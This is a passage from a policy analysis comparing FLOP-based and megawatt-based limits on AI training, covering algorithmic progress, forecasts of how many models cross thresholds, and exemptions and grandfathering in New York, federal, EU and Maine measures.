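Most estimates of g are based on specifications. Epoch AI takes the performance figures for its database of more than 180 AI chips from manufacturers' data sheets. SemiAnalysis has only begun to extend its own work from rated power to measured power draw, according to its *Thermal design power*.

The most helpful evidence would be the metered electricity and useful FLOP of comparable training runs on successive generations of chips, with the precision recorded for each run. Dividing FLOP by energy would show how much of the improvement in chip specifications is achieved in a working data center. Inference needs a separate series in tokens per unit of energy, using the same model and response speed, because FLOP counts don't reflect the gains from faster memory. Regulators would also need to know how quickly owners replace old chips, since that determines how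 far existing sites lag behind the best one a developer could build.

The Senate bill would collect part of this by requiring public quarterly reports on every AI data center's energy use, water use, noise, emissions and jobs. It doesn't require reporting the number or type of chips, or how much computing they do. If the bill added those three items, the Department of Energy could use data from actual sites to tell Congress how much more computing 20 MW allowed than it had the year before.

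## What cheaper computing and better algorithms do to a FLOP line

Better chips allow more computing under a fixed megawatt line but not under a FLOP line, because 10^25 operations is the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. They do make the FLOP line cheaper to reach, so more developers cross it each year and the law may come to cover more models than its drafters intended. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so models as powerful as the ones that worried the drafters fall below the line.

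### How many models cross a fixed line

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, the 10^25 FLOP run that cost $14 million in the earlier example would cost about $3.8 million five years later, and the cost of the 10^26 FLOP run would fall from $140 million to about $38 million.

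Growing budgets matter at least as much as falling prices. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, combined the two in a forecast of how many released models would exceed fixed FLOP lines by the end of 2028. They started with 296 models released between 2017 and 2023, taken from Epoch AI's database of notable models, and worked in four steps:

1. They projected that the total computing used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of the historical rate, 6.3, and another forecaster's estimate of 3.4, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
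2. They assumed that 40% of this computing would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Inference, experiments and other uses take the rest.
3. They gave each year's largest training run between 5% and 50% of the training total.
4. They divided the training total among models of different sizes, following past patterns. About 90% goes to runs within a factor of ten of the largest.

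They then drew models at random from each size class until that class's share of the computing ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
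| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed-line columns count every model released so far, but the last column, which holds steady at 14 to 16, counts only the year's new ones. The table therefore somewhat exaggerates how much more manageable a line tied to the largest run would be than a fixed one. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, so tying the line to the largest run would still cut a regulator's new cases that year by about two-thirds.

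Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell within its 90% ranges. This is limited support because they built the method with data from the same years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a similar projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. But both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI also lowered its investment assumptions because its first versions implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030. A power shortage, whether caused by physical or legal limits, would slow the growth in these counts.

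The counts to date roughly fit the forecast at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI identified 33 models above that line in a list whose newest models date from mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22, while the forecast for the end of 2025 was 45. The forecast may be too high at 10^26. Only two models on the list are estimated to exceed that level, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The median forecast is for 17 more models to cross 10^26 in 2026, but Anthropic says most of its releases that year stayed at or below that level.

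These counts are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers total training compute from the model's test scores. When it checked this method against known cases, the results were off by an average factor of 2.2.

I'm not sure that 165 models would be too many. The 33 on Epoch AI's list come from about a dozen developers, and a company with five models above the line can reuse much of its safety paperwork. It's harder to say whether danger depends on a model's absolute training compute or on how close the model is to the frontier, a question Kumar and Manning also raise. If it depends on absolute compute, a growing count means that more developers are building models that need oversight, and the law should cover them. If the main danger comes from new abilities that nobody has learned to defend against,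 the abilities of most of the 165 would no longer be new by 2028.

### The yearly gain from better algorithms

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a given capability. Let *a* be the factor by which the required computation falls each year. If a capability takes F0 operations when a law takes effect, then after t years it takes:

F(t) = F0 ÷ a^t

Barnett (2025) assumes that the FLOP needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of published estimates from 3 to 60, so wide that a FLOP limit could weaken slowly or fail altogether. At a factor of 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and drop below the EU's line of 10^25 about five weeks later.

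The next table shows the same example at other rates. The lowest, 1.9, comes from a small-scale experiment, and 10 is simply a value inside the published range.

| Yearly gain, a | FLOP needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Where a 10^25 line would have to move to cover the same capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
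| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

With a tenfold gain each year, the EU's line for the riskiest models would have to fall from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP within two years. The Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at that lower level. By May 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 324 models that were probably above it.

The 1.9 figure comes from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model design and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

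Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, so it's hard to know how far the result carries over to larger runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, because they have room to absorb mediocre text. But they also think the main benefit of better designs has been to make enormous runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A design that splits a model into specialized parts might save only about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make a run at 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

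A regulator with a line at 10^25 FLOP needs to know the gain from newer designs at that scale. Measuring it directly would mean training old and new designs at full size, which would cost around $14 million a run under the earlier assumptions. Developers probably already have much of this information from their own experiments.

A strict FLOP line would probably do little to slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Barnett examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used to develop each one. A cap at the total used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s per researcher or company. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so the real projects used more computing, but researchers under a cap would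 also have used it more carefully. The treaty ceilings of 10^24 FLOP and above are much looser than either cap. This is why the plan in Barnett's later paper also restricts research into better algorithms, which would be far more intrusive to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Some people read OpenAI's recent figures as a sign that algorithms are now improving much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses Pachocki published. Until early 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

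This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has begun to improve quickly, but it isn't an estimate of *a*. Loss falls when a developer uses more computation, better data or better algorithms, and we can't tell from the losses alone how much each contributed. If OpenAI used far more computation, its new models are further above the FLOP line than before, and the law works as planned. But if the improvement came from better algorithms, a competitor could soon train equally good models while staying below the line.

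gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and began using much more computation. The post doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it. I find it plausible, and it would mean the current rate includes a one-time catch-up.

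The figure of seven also depends on a very low starting rate. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company's models got much better through later training. The multiple is therefore weak evidence of how much faster AI as a whole is improving. The test text was also only a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the company changed how its models divide text into tokens partway through the series, which may have affected the scores.

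Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is more relevant because it gives training totals. It suggests that at least one company has made large gains without much larger training runs. A series of such totals, published with each model's loss, would let researchers properly estimate *a*.

### Capability that the total doesn't reflect

Even a perfect estimate of pretraining efficiency would miss much of the problem, because a FLOP line gives equal weight to every operation it counts, however useful, and leaves others out.

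Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for relatively little computation. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI probably built from it. The share of correct answers rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, though o1 also spent more time on each answer. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining computation, so a regulator looking at total training computation would have seen little difference between the two models.

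This weakness could shrink as reinforcement learning uses more computation. Epoch AI reported that computation for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. As it becomes a large share of the total, more of these models will cross the line under a law that counts it. Total computation would still be a poor measure of capability if one operation of reinforcement learning continued to add as much capability as several of pretraining.

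Distillation is harder to handle because most of the computation happens in another model's training run. A small model learns more per example from the outputs of a large one, its teacher, than from ordinary text. An early demonstration, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the original training computation. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24, well under the EU's line. Few developers will get a ratio that good at the frontier, but a copy can fall well short of its teacher and still be a problem.

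If a drafter added the teacher's training to the student's total, every small model distilled from a large one would count as large, including harmless ones for phones. Epoch AI points to other computing that rules tend to leave out, such as training the separate *reward models* that grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A definition could include all of these, but nobody yet knows how much capability an operation of each kind adds, so counting more of them wouldn't necessarily give a better total.

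The biggest gap in a FLOP line is heavier inference. A developer or user can let a model reason for longer, make many attempts and keep the best one, or use tools such as a web browser, and none of this adds to training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that compensates at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but there is indirect evidence that the effect is substantial. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around when developers adopted heavier inference and more reinforcement learning. One index, from a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

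Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, found that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to inference. It covered the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI. It left out the California and New York laws, which also use training operations to decide which models to cover. Once a model qualifies, some duties apply to its use, such as reporting serious incidents in the EU. But no rule extends those duties to a model below the line when someone runs it with a thousand times the usual computation.

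Cloud companies' customer records could help fill this gap. This would be harder for inference than for training, because inference arrives as vast numbers of small requests, often sent by other software. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible inference controls already have a technical basis in commercial products. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

### Updating the line

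The European Commission can change its 10^25 FLOP threshold, but cheaper computing and better algorithms call for opposite changes. It would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable as computing gets cheaper, and lower it to keep covering the same capabilities when algorithms improve.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would delay the growth in the number of models covered by about two years. Kumar and Manning forecast that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, close to the 77 they expect to exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026. But the higher threshold would also exempt models trained with up to ten times as much compute, which is equivalent to about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year. The Commission can designate dangerous models below the threshold individually,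 which reduces this problem, but it has to know about them first.

Epoch AI also doubts that revising the FLOP line would be enough. Periodic revisions would work if only pretraining algorithms were improving, but developers also keep changing which methods they use, so the meaning of a FLOP total changes too.

A line set relative to the largest run would solve the workload problem automatically. A regulator could, for example, cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest model to date. But one company's decision would then change the rules for everyone else. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest known run before Grok-3 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the line at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 alone would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much computation as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B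 would have gone from well above the line to just below it, without being any less dangerous.

Relative lines also let capability grow much faster. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the most capable model below the line improves as much in one year as it would from 15 times the computation, and in two years as much as it would from 225 times. I think this makes a relative line unsuitable for anyone worried about a fixed level of danger, although a small agency could reasonably use one to choose which models to look at first.

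The most useful fix is to add capability tests as a second stage, which fits the role Heim and Koessler give to training compute as an initial filter. If the line covers too many models, developers whose models do poorly on tests of dangerous abilities can be excused from the heavier duties. But models below the line are never tested, so the regulator has to lower it to catch them. In 2023, Kumar and Manning's data had four models above 10^25 FLOP and 19 above 10^24. Lowering the line from 10^25 to 10^24 would mean testing nearly five times as many models, so the first round of tests would have to be cheap.

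The tests would also have to reflect how people use the models. A test that allows a single attempt and no tools would miss what heavier inference adds, as the FLOP line does. Tests can't fill this role for an outright prohibition on training, because they come after the model is trained. A treaty with a ceiling on training compute has to keep lowering the ceiling, restrict research, or both.

### Which line weakens faster

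More efficient chips allow more computation under a megawatt limit. They also let more developers afford to reach a FLOP limit, so that limit constrains more of them. Algorithmic progress weakens both limits because developers need less computation to reach a given capability.

| Change | Effect on a megawatt line | Effect on a FLOP line |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | Each legal site does more computing | More developers cross the line; the computing allowed below it stays the same |
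| Better algorithms | Each legal site can train a more capable model | More capable models fit below the line |
| Heavier inference | Uses power that the site could have spent on training | No effect on the total, so no limit |
| Correction needed | Lower the line | Raise it to limit the number of models, lower it to keep covering the same capabilities |

FLOP limits and megawatt limits can be compared directly as limits on capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, or about 40 MW of H100s for 100 days. One country forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and another forbids sites above 4 MW. Both limits are a tenth of what the capability requires today. The FLOP needed falls by a factor of *a* each year. The power needed falls by a factor of *a* times *g*, where *g* is the yearly gain in chip efficiency, about 1.4.

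| Yearly algorithmic gain, a | Years until the capability fits under 10^25 FLOP | Years until it fits under 4 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The megawatt line always fails first here, but the time between the two failures shrinks as algorithms improve faster. If algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, the gap is less than two months, and a legislature that takes a year to amend a law would be too late to update either line before it fails. The durability argument for a FLOP line is strongest if algorithms improve slowly.

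The table includes only gains from training, and gains from inference, which a FLOP line does not limit, could reverse the order. If heavier inference added as much capability each year as multiplying training computation by more than 1.4, and a megawatt line blocked all of that gain, the FLOP line would weaken faster than the megawatt line. In practice a megawatt line would block only some of the gain, because limited power restricts how many difficult problems a site can work on at once, but a small site can still spend a very long time on one.

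An evaluator could settle whether the FLOP line or the megawatt line decays faster by recording, each year, the smallest training FLOP and the smallest facility power with which any developer had reached a fixed score on the same tests, counting only runs of 100 days or less. If the smallest FLOP total fell threefold a year and the smallest power fell fourfold, the megawatt line would be decaying faster. Developers would have to report their training FLOP by stage, including any teacher model, along with the power and duration of each run.

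The evaluator would also need to run the tests twice, once with a tight limit on inference and no tools, and once with a generous inference budget. If the smallest training total fell much faster in the second series, heavier inference would be weakening the FLOP line in a way the first series couldn't show.

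## Exempting hospitals, universities, government and enterprise cloud

A megawatt limit affects more bystanders than a FLOP limit from the day it takes effect. A hospital network that stores scans, a tax agency that processes returns and a university that simulates the climate can all fill large buildings with servers without training a frontier model. A legislature that wants to use a megawatt limit to slow AI without restricting these users has to exempt them.

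A FLOP limit needs few exemptions. Suppose a hospital rents 100 H100s for a year to train a model that reads X-rays. It would use 876,000 chip-hours, about an eighth of what 10^25 FLOP takes and an eightieth of what 10^26 takes. With 100 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, the year's total would be about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the EU's and California's thresholds apply only to broadly capable models, so neither would cover a model that only reads X-rays.

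### Exempting by size, use or owner

The simplest exemption is a high threshold, such as the 50 MW one in Governor Hochul's Executive Order 62, because officials don't have to judge what a building is for. State Senator Gonzalez defends a size threshold in the New York State Senate announcement of her bill, arguing that most data centers don't strain the grid as hyperscale ones do. But a high threshold also exempts AI sites below it and still covers the largest ordinary users. Davis Wright Tremaine says hyperscale sites typically use more than 100 MW, so a 60 MW building could exceed Hochul's threshold without being one of the "hyperscale" sites her office wants to pause.

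Hochul's order also exempts facilities "primarily used for" manufacturing, research, education or medical care. According to ISOC LIVE, research includes quantum computing and biomedical research, and education includes accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. The order exempts Empire AI, a state program that gives researchers a shared supercomputer, by name, so it doesn't have to qualify under these general categories as other facilities do. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the Empire AI consortium as a not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages a state-owned institute at the university in Buffalo. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) counts more than 130 research projects on Empire AI's Alpha supercomputer.

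A11560, which New York's legislature passed in June, exempts a facility used for research if a "public research institution" owns most of it, operates it or otherwise controls it. The bill's definitions don't explain that phrase. A state university should qualify, but a private one such as Columbia probably wouldn't, even if its researchers did the same work. The bill's definition of "computing infrastructure" also excludes manufacturing, but it contains no exemption for hospitals, schools or government agencies.

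New York's executive order exempts education, medical care and Empire AI, but the bill's definition of a data center contains none of these exemptions. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes both measures as having them, so companies and hospitals shouldn't rely on summaries of the bill on this point. The bill's wording could still change, since Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported in July that negotiations over a revised version were continuing.

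The federal bill names no exempt users. Its sponsors rely on the phrase "at scale" and on the tests for rack power and liquid cooling to separate AI from everything else.

### Four buildings under each rule

The table applies these texts to four new buildings, on the assumption that each needs a discretionary permit from New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), the only kind that Hochul's order pauses. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* points out that developers can still get more routine DEC approvals, such as registrations.

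| Building | Executive Order 62 | A11560 | Federal bill | 10^26 FLOP line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW data center for a hospital network's own records and scans | Probably exempt | Paused | Barred if it has dense or liquid-cooled racks | Not affected |
| 25 MW supercomputer at a state university | Below the line, and exempt as research | Exempt | Barred | Affected only if a project trains a model that large |
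| Government agency renting 5 MW in a 60 MW commercial building | Paused, with the whole building | Paused, with the whole building | Depends on the building's racks, cooling and AI use | Not affected |
| 60 MW cloud region with 15% of its power on AI chips | Paused | Paused | Barred if the AI racks are dense or liquid-cooled | Affects a developer whose training run crosses it, not the building |

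The hospital's data center is probably exempt under the order, but an official could decide that a separate building full of servers isn't "primarily used for" medical care, because nobody treats patients there. Phillips Lytle (2026) reads the order more loosely, as exempting data centers that "support" medical care and the other listed uses. This reading makes more sense, since the medical exemption would otherwise cover almost no data centers. But it might also exempt the data center of a company that sells billing software to hospitals.

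Under A11560, a hospital that processes data only for itself could argue that it doesn't provide "data processing services". That argument would probably fail, because the bill also lists "computing infrastructure", which isn't limited to services for others. The Business Council of New York State complains that the definition would "inadvertently capture" major computing projects that don't function as data centers. The council gives no examples, but a hospital's record system may be one.

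The university's supercomputer needs dense, liquid-cooled racks and more than 20 MW, so the federal bill would stop its construction even if it were used only for climate research. The order and A11560 would both allow it, though A11560 would probably pause the project if the university were private.

A large research machine could be used to train a frontier model. If the university filled all 25 MW with H100s, one model could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 162 days, or in 17 days with Rubin chips at 8-bit precision. But universities usually divide such machines among many users. If 130 projects shared the Rubin version equally for a year, each would get about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not affect any of these projects, but it would still apply if one project took over the machine to train a frontier model.

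None of the three megawatt measures exempts government computing as such, and all of them go by the size of the whole building, however little of it an agency rents. An agency renting 5 MW in a large shared building therefore has to wait, while the same 5 MW in its own building would be too small for a pause under either New York measure. This encourages agencies to build small separate server rooms, which usually use more electricity for overhead than large shared buildings do.

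### Is a company's AI training site "research"?

AI companies call much of their work research, with some justification. Training a new model is an experiment with an uncertain result, and the people who run it publish papers. A data center that only trains models fits the phrase "primarily used for research" better than one that also runs a chatbot.

The order's exclusion does not limit research to universities or nonprofits, and Hodgson Russ calls the category "defined broadly". If a company successfully claimed that training frontier models is research, the order would exempt its data center but pause one of the same size that hosts websites.

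A court would have good reasons to reject a company's claim that its AI training site is exempt as research. The order describes covered facilities as providing data storage, cloud computing or content delivery to customers, "internal operations" or affiliated businesses, and a company's own training site could fall under internal operations. The order also cites AI as a cause of the growth in demand it responds to. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* lists "higher education research" as an exempt category, which is narrower than the education exemption in ISOC LIVE's summary. But it also lists research separately, so a company could still try to use the general research category.

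A11560's owner test excludes the company more easily, because a private AI developer isn't a public research institution. But the institution only needs to operate the building, so an AI company could own a site and hire a state university to run it. The clause also requires research use but sets no minimum share of the computing. The university could use a tenth of the computing for research, rent the rest to the company and argue that the whole site was exempt.

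### Who decides what a building is "primarily" for

The DEC decides which applications the order puts on hold. Before it accepts an application as complete, it may require the applicant to state in writing whether the project involves a data center. Kosek and Lee (2026) think in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the order's reach is extended mainly by this question, because a developer can't avoid the pause just by leaving "data center" out of its application.

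The question leaves open how to measure a building's main use. Suppose a university runs a dense research cluster in a 60 MW building. The cluster uses 36 MW but only a fifth of the floor, and a cloud company uses the other 24 MW and the rest of the space. If officials measure by electricity, research is the main use and the cloud company gets 24 MW of exempt capacity. If they measure by floor area, cloud computing is the main use and the university has to wait.

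A building with no majority use is even harder to classify. If medical care accounts for 35% of the electricity, education for 25% and cloud services for 40%, the exempt uses add up to 60%, but cloud is the largest single use. The order's wording, as ISOC LIVE gives it, doesn't settle whether to add the exempt uses together, so an applicant could honestly choose whichever method favors its project.

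### When the use changes

A developer might get permits for a biomedical research center and then lose its tenant to bankruptcy. If an AI company moved in, the DEC would have no application to hold, because the order applies only to permits for construction or expansion. The pause may well end before anyone can finish and re-let a building of this size. But a permanent law with the same exemption would have the same gap, and a developer could plan to exploit it.

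A11560 is somewhat better here because some of its requirements continue after construction, including separate utility rates for large data centers. If a state university sold its 25 MW supercomputer to an AI company, the site would no longer qualify for the exemption and the company would face those rates. But the exemption clause doesn't require anyone to report the sale. A change from climate research to commercial AI would be even harder to notice if the university kept control, since the building's owner and electricity use might not change.

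### Enterprise cloud

Enterprise cloud is computing that organizations rent for ordinary business, such as payroll, databases and websites. Hospitals, schools and agencies rent a lot of it, so a law that exempts their own buildings but covers cloud sites treats the same work differently depending on who owns the servers. If ten hospitals each rent 2 MW in a 60 MW cloud building to run their records systems, they use a third of its power. That isn't enough to make medical care the primary use, so Hochul's order pauses the building. A hospital network that owned a 60 MW data center would probably be exempt.

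The order deliberately covers cloud computing, which is reasonable for a measure meant to protect the grid. That goal gives no reason to exempt hospitals either. Their exemption reflects a judgment that medical care is worth the burden on the grid, and a governor could reasonably decide that office software is not.

A law meant to restrain AI would be excessive if it covered the whole cloud region, because 51 of the region's 60 MW have little to do with AI. But exempting the whole region is risky, because the remaining 9 MW can power about 6,400 H100s, which would take 45 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 450 days to reach 10^26. The same power can run 3,600 Rubin chips, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days at 8-bit precision if one customer had all of them on a fast enough network.

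The same hardware can detect credit card fraud for a bank in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, with only a change of software. A cloud company therefore can't ensure that a site stays in enterprise use by installing a special enterprise chip. Its promise that the site is for enterprise customers reflects only its current contracts, which it may replace next year.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to exempt the AI that enterprise customers use. A bank that replaces its call center with a chatbot is an ordinary cloud customer, but it also causes the kind of job losses that Sanders cites in support of the federal bill. Someone worried only about frontier training could exempt the chatbot, while Sanders would have good reason to count its electricity toward the limit.

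### Defense and research under the EU's FLOP line

The drafters of a FLOP limit don't need to exempt hospitals, but they do have to decide whether to exempt militaries and laboratories, which are among the few users outside the AI industry that might train very large models. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a private contractor. The EU has a constitutional reason for this exclusion, because national security remains the responsibility of each member country.

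The word "exclusively" in the Act's defense exclusion is much stricter than "primarily" in Hochul's order. If a company sells the same AI system to an army and to insurance companies, the Act applies. Under the Act's preamble, anyone who uses a military system for civilian purposes has to make it comply. But the exclusion refers to AI "systems", meaning finished products, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the models inside them. It is therefore less clear whether the exclusion covers a general-purpose model that a company trains only for an army.

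The Act excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A university that trains a large model to study how such models learn is therefore outside the Act. A company could try to claim the same exclusion for a model it uses only in its own laboratory, but it must notify the Commission of any model above 10^25 FLOP that it intends to sell.

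New York took a narrower approach in the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research, and a company can't claim to be one.

These exclusions do limited damage in laws that require safety plans and incident reports. They would be a serious mistake in a treaty that prohibits dangerous training runs, because a model is no safer when an army or a university trains it. A treaty could still give military laboratories more secrecy, for example by letting inspectors check total chip-hours without seeing the model.

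### Wording and reports that would settle the doubtful cases

Most of the doubtful cases come from a few missing definitions, and a drafter could supply them in a page:

- *Research* would not include training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 operations, counting work at other sites. A biomedical company could keep its exemption, and a frontier developer couldn't get one by calling its training site a laboratory.
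- *Primarily* would mean at least 75% of the electricity for computing over 12 months, with all exempt uses added together. The 75% is a choice, but any published figure would stop applicants from picking between power and floor area.
- *Medical care* would include an organization's computing for its own patients, wherever the servers are. It would not include selling software to hospitals.
- *Change of use* would end the exemption. The owner would have to report a sale, or a fall below 75%, within 30 days and then apply for any approval that the exemption had let it skip.

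Landlords generally know how much power each tenant uses because they bill for it, so the 75% test wouldn't require much new equipment. A new building has no billing records, so its owner would have to give a forecast that officials could check after the first year.

These changes would settle the hospital's case and make the university's safer, but they wouldn't help the agency in the commercial building. Even if the law exempted government computing and subtracted the agency's 5 MW, the other 55 MW would still exceed Hochul's threshold. The agency would need a rule that let the landlord build the exempt part first.

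For cloud sites, a law aimed at AI could apply its megawatt limit only to the power that AI chips and their share of the cooling can draw. The example region would then count as 9 MW. The company would have to report any increase before installing more chips, and the regulator would have to add up the AI power across all the company's regions, because ten such regions would contain 90 MW of AI hardware. This approach wouldn't suit Hochul's order, since the grid has to supply all 60 MW in each region.

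A regulator would also want to know about any customer whose work on AI chips could add up to 10^25 FLOP. The cloud company's billing records already contain the chip-hours, but the reporting threshold has to depend on the chip, because 10^25 FLOP takes 7 million hours on H100s and about 400,000 on Rubins at 8-bit precision. A bank that runs a busy chatbot might exceed either number without training anything, so the regulator should ask what the customer is doing before imposing any penalty.

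## Which existing facilities and models a new line would spare

*Grandfathering* protects whatever already exists or is under way when a law takes effect, whoever owns it. It can leave far more computing outside the law than an indefinite exemption for one kind of user, such as hospitals. A worldwide ban on new sites, for example, would spare all 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, which have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts.

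### What a project must have done by the cut-off

Under Governor Hochul's Executive Order 62, a project is exempt from the pause if the DEC, the state's environmental agency, found its permit application complete before July 14, 2026. DLA Piper points out that having started construction does not exempt a project. Kosek and Lee think the order doesn't affect permit renewals for ongoing construction, because its text doesn't mention them, but they advise owners to confirm this with the DEC.

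A11560, the bill New York's legislature passed in June, would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) for one year from issuing approvals to data centers of 20 MW or more. It would exempt those "commencing construction" on or before the day it takes effect. The DEC could also renew or modify permits it had already issued.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites as soon as the bill became law. Existing sites could keep operating.

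Maine's LD 307 also had no grandfathering clause. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have paused state and local permits until November 1, 2027, including approvals for "operation", so a data center already running might have had trouble if it needed a new approval.

The table applies the four texts to AI sites that still need a discretionary state permit for the work.

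| Project | Executive Order 62 | A11560 | LD 307 (vetoed) | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW site with foundations poured but an incomplete state application | Paused | Spared | Paused | Stopped |
| 60 MW site with a complete state application but no construction | Spared | Paused | Paused | Barred |
| Operating 60 MW site that wants to add 30 MW | Paused | Probably spared | Paused | Barred |

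The A11560 entry for the operating site is based on a literal reading of the bill. The bill counts all commonly owned facilities at a site as one data center, and construction of this one began years ago. Its owner could argue that the exception covers any later addition, even another 200 MW. The sponsors probably meant to protect only buildings that were unfinished when the pause began.

A11560 also gives developers time to start building before it takes effect. In June, Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that Hochul had until December to approve the bill, which takes effect when she signs it. The bill doesn't define "commencing construction", so clearing a lot might count. The clause could still change. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* notes that Hochul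 can make her signature conditional on amendments, and that Senator Gonzalez expects some.

Hochul's order is harder to avoid by rushing an application, because it applied from the day she signed it and the DEC decides when an application is complete. A legislature could get a similar result by exempting only construction that began before the bill was introduced.

### The Maine veto

LD 307 failed because it didn't spare one project, at the former Androscoggin Mill in the town of Jay. The paper mill had a boiler explosion in 2020 and closed in 2023. It had provided about 22 percent of the town's tax base, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. JGT2 Redevelopment bought the property in December 2023 and, the Portland Press Herald reports, demolished about 425,000 square feet of unusable buildings.

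JGT2 planned a $550 million data center there. News From The States reported that it would take over the mill's 82 MW agreement with the local utility, which is about four times LD 307's threshold.

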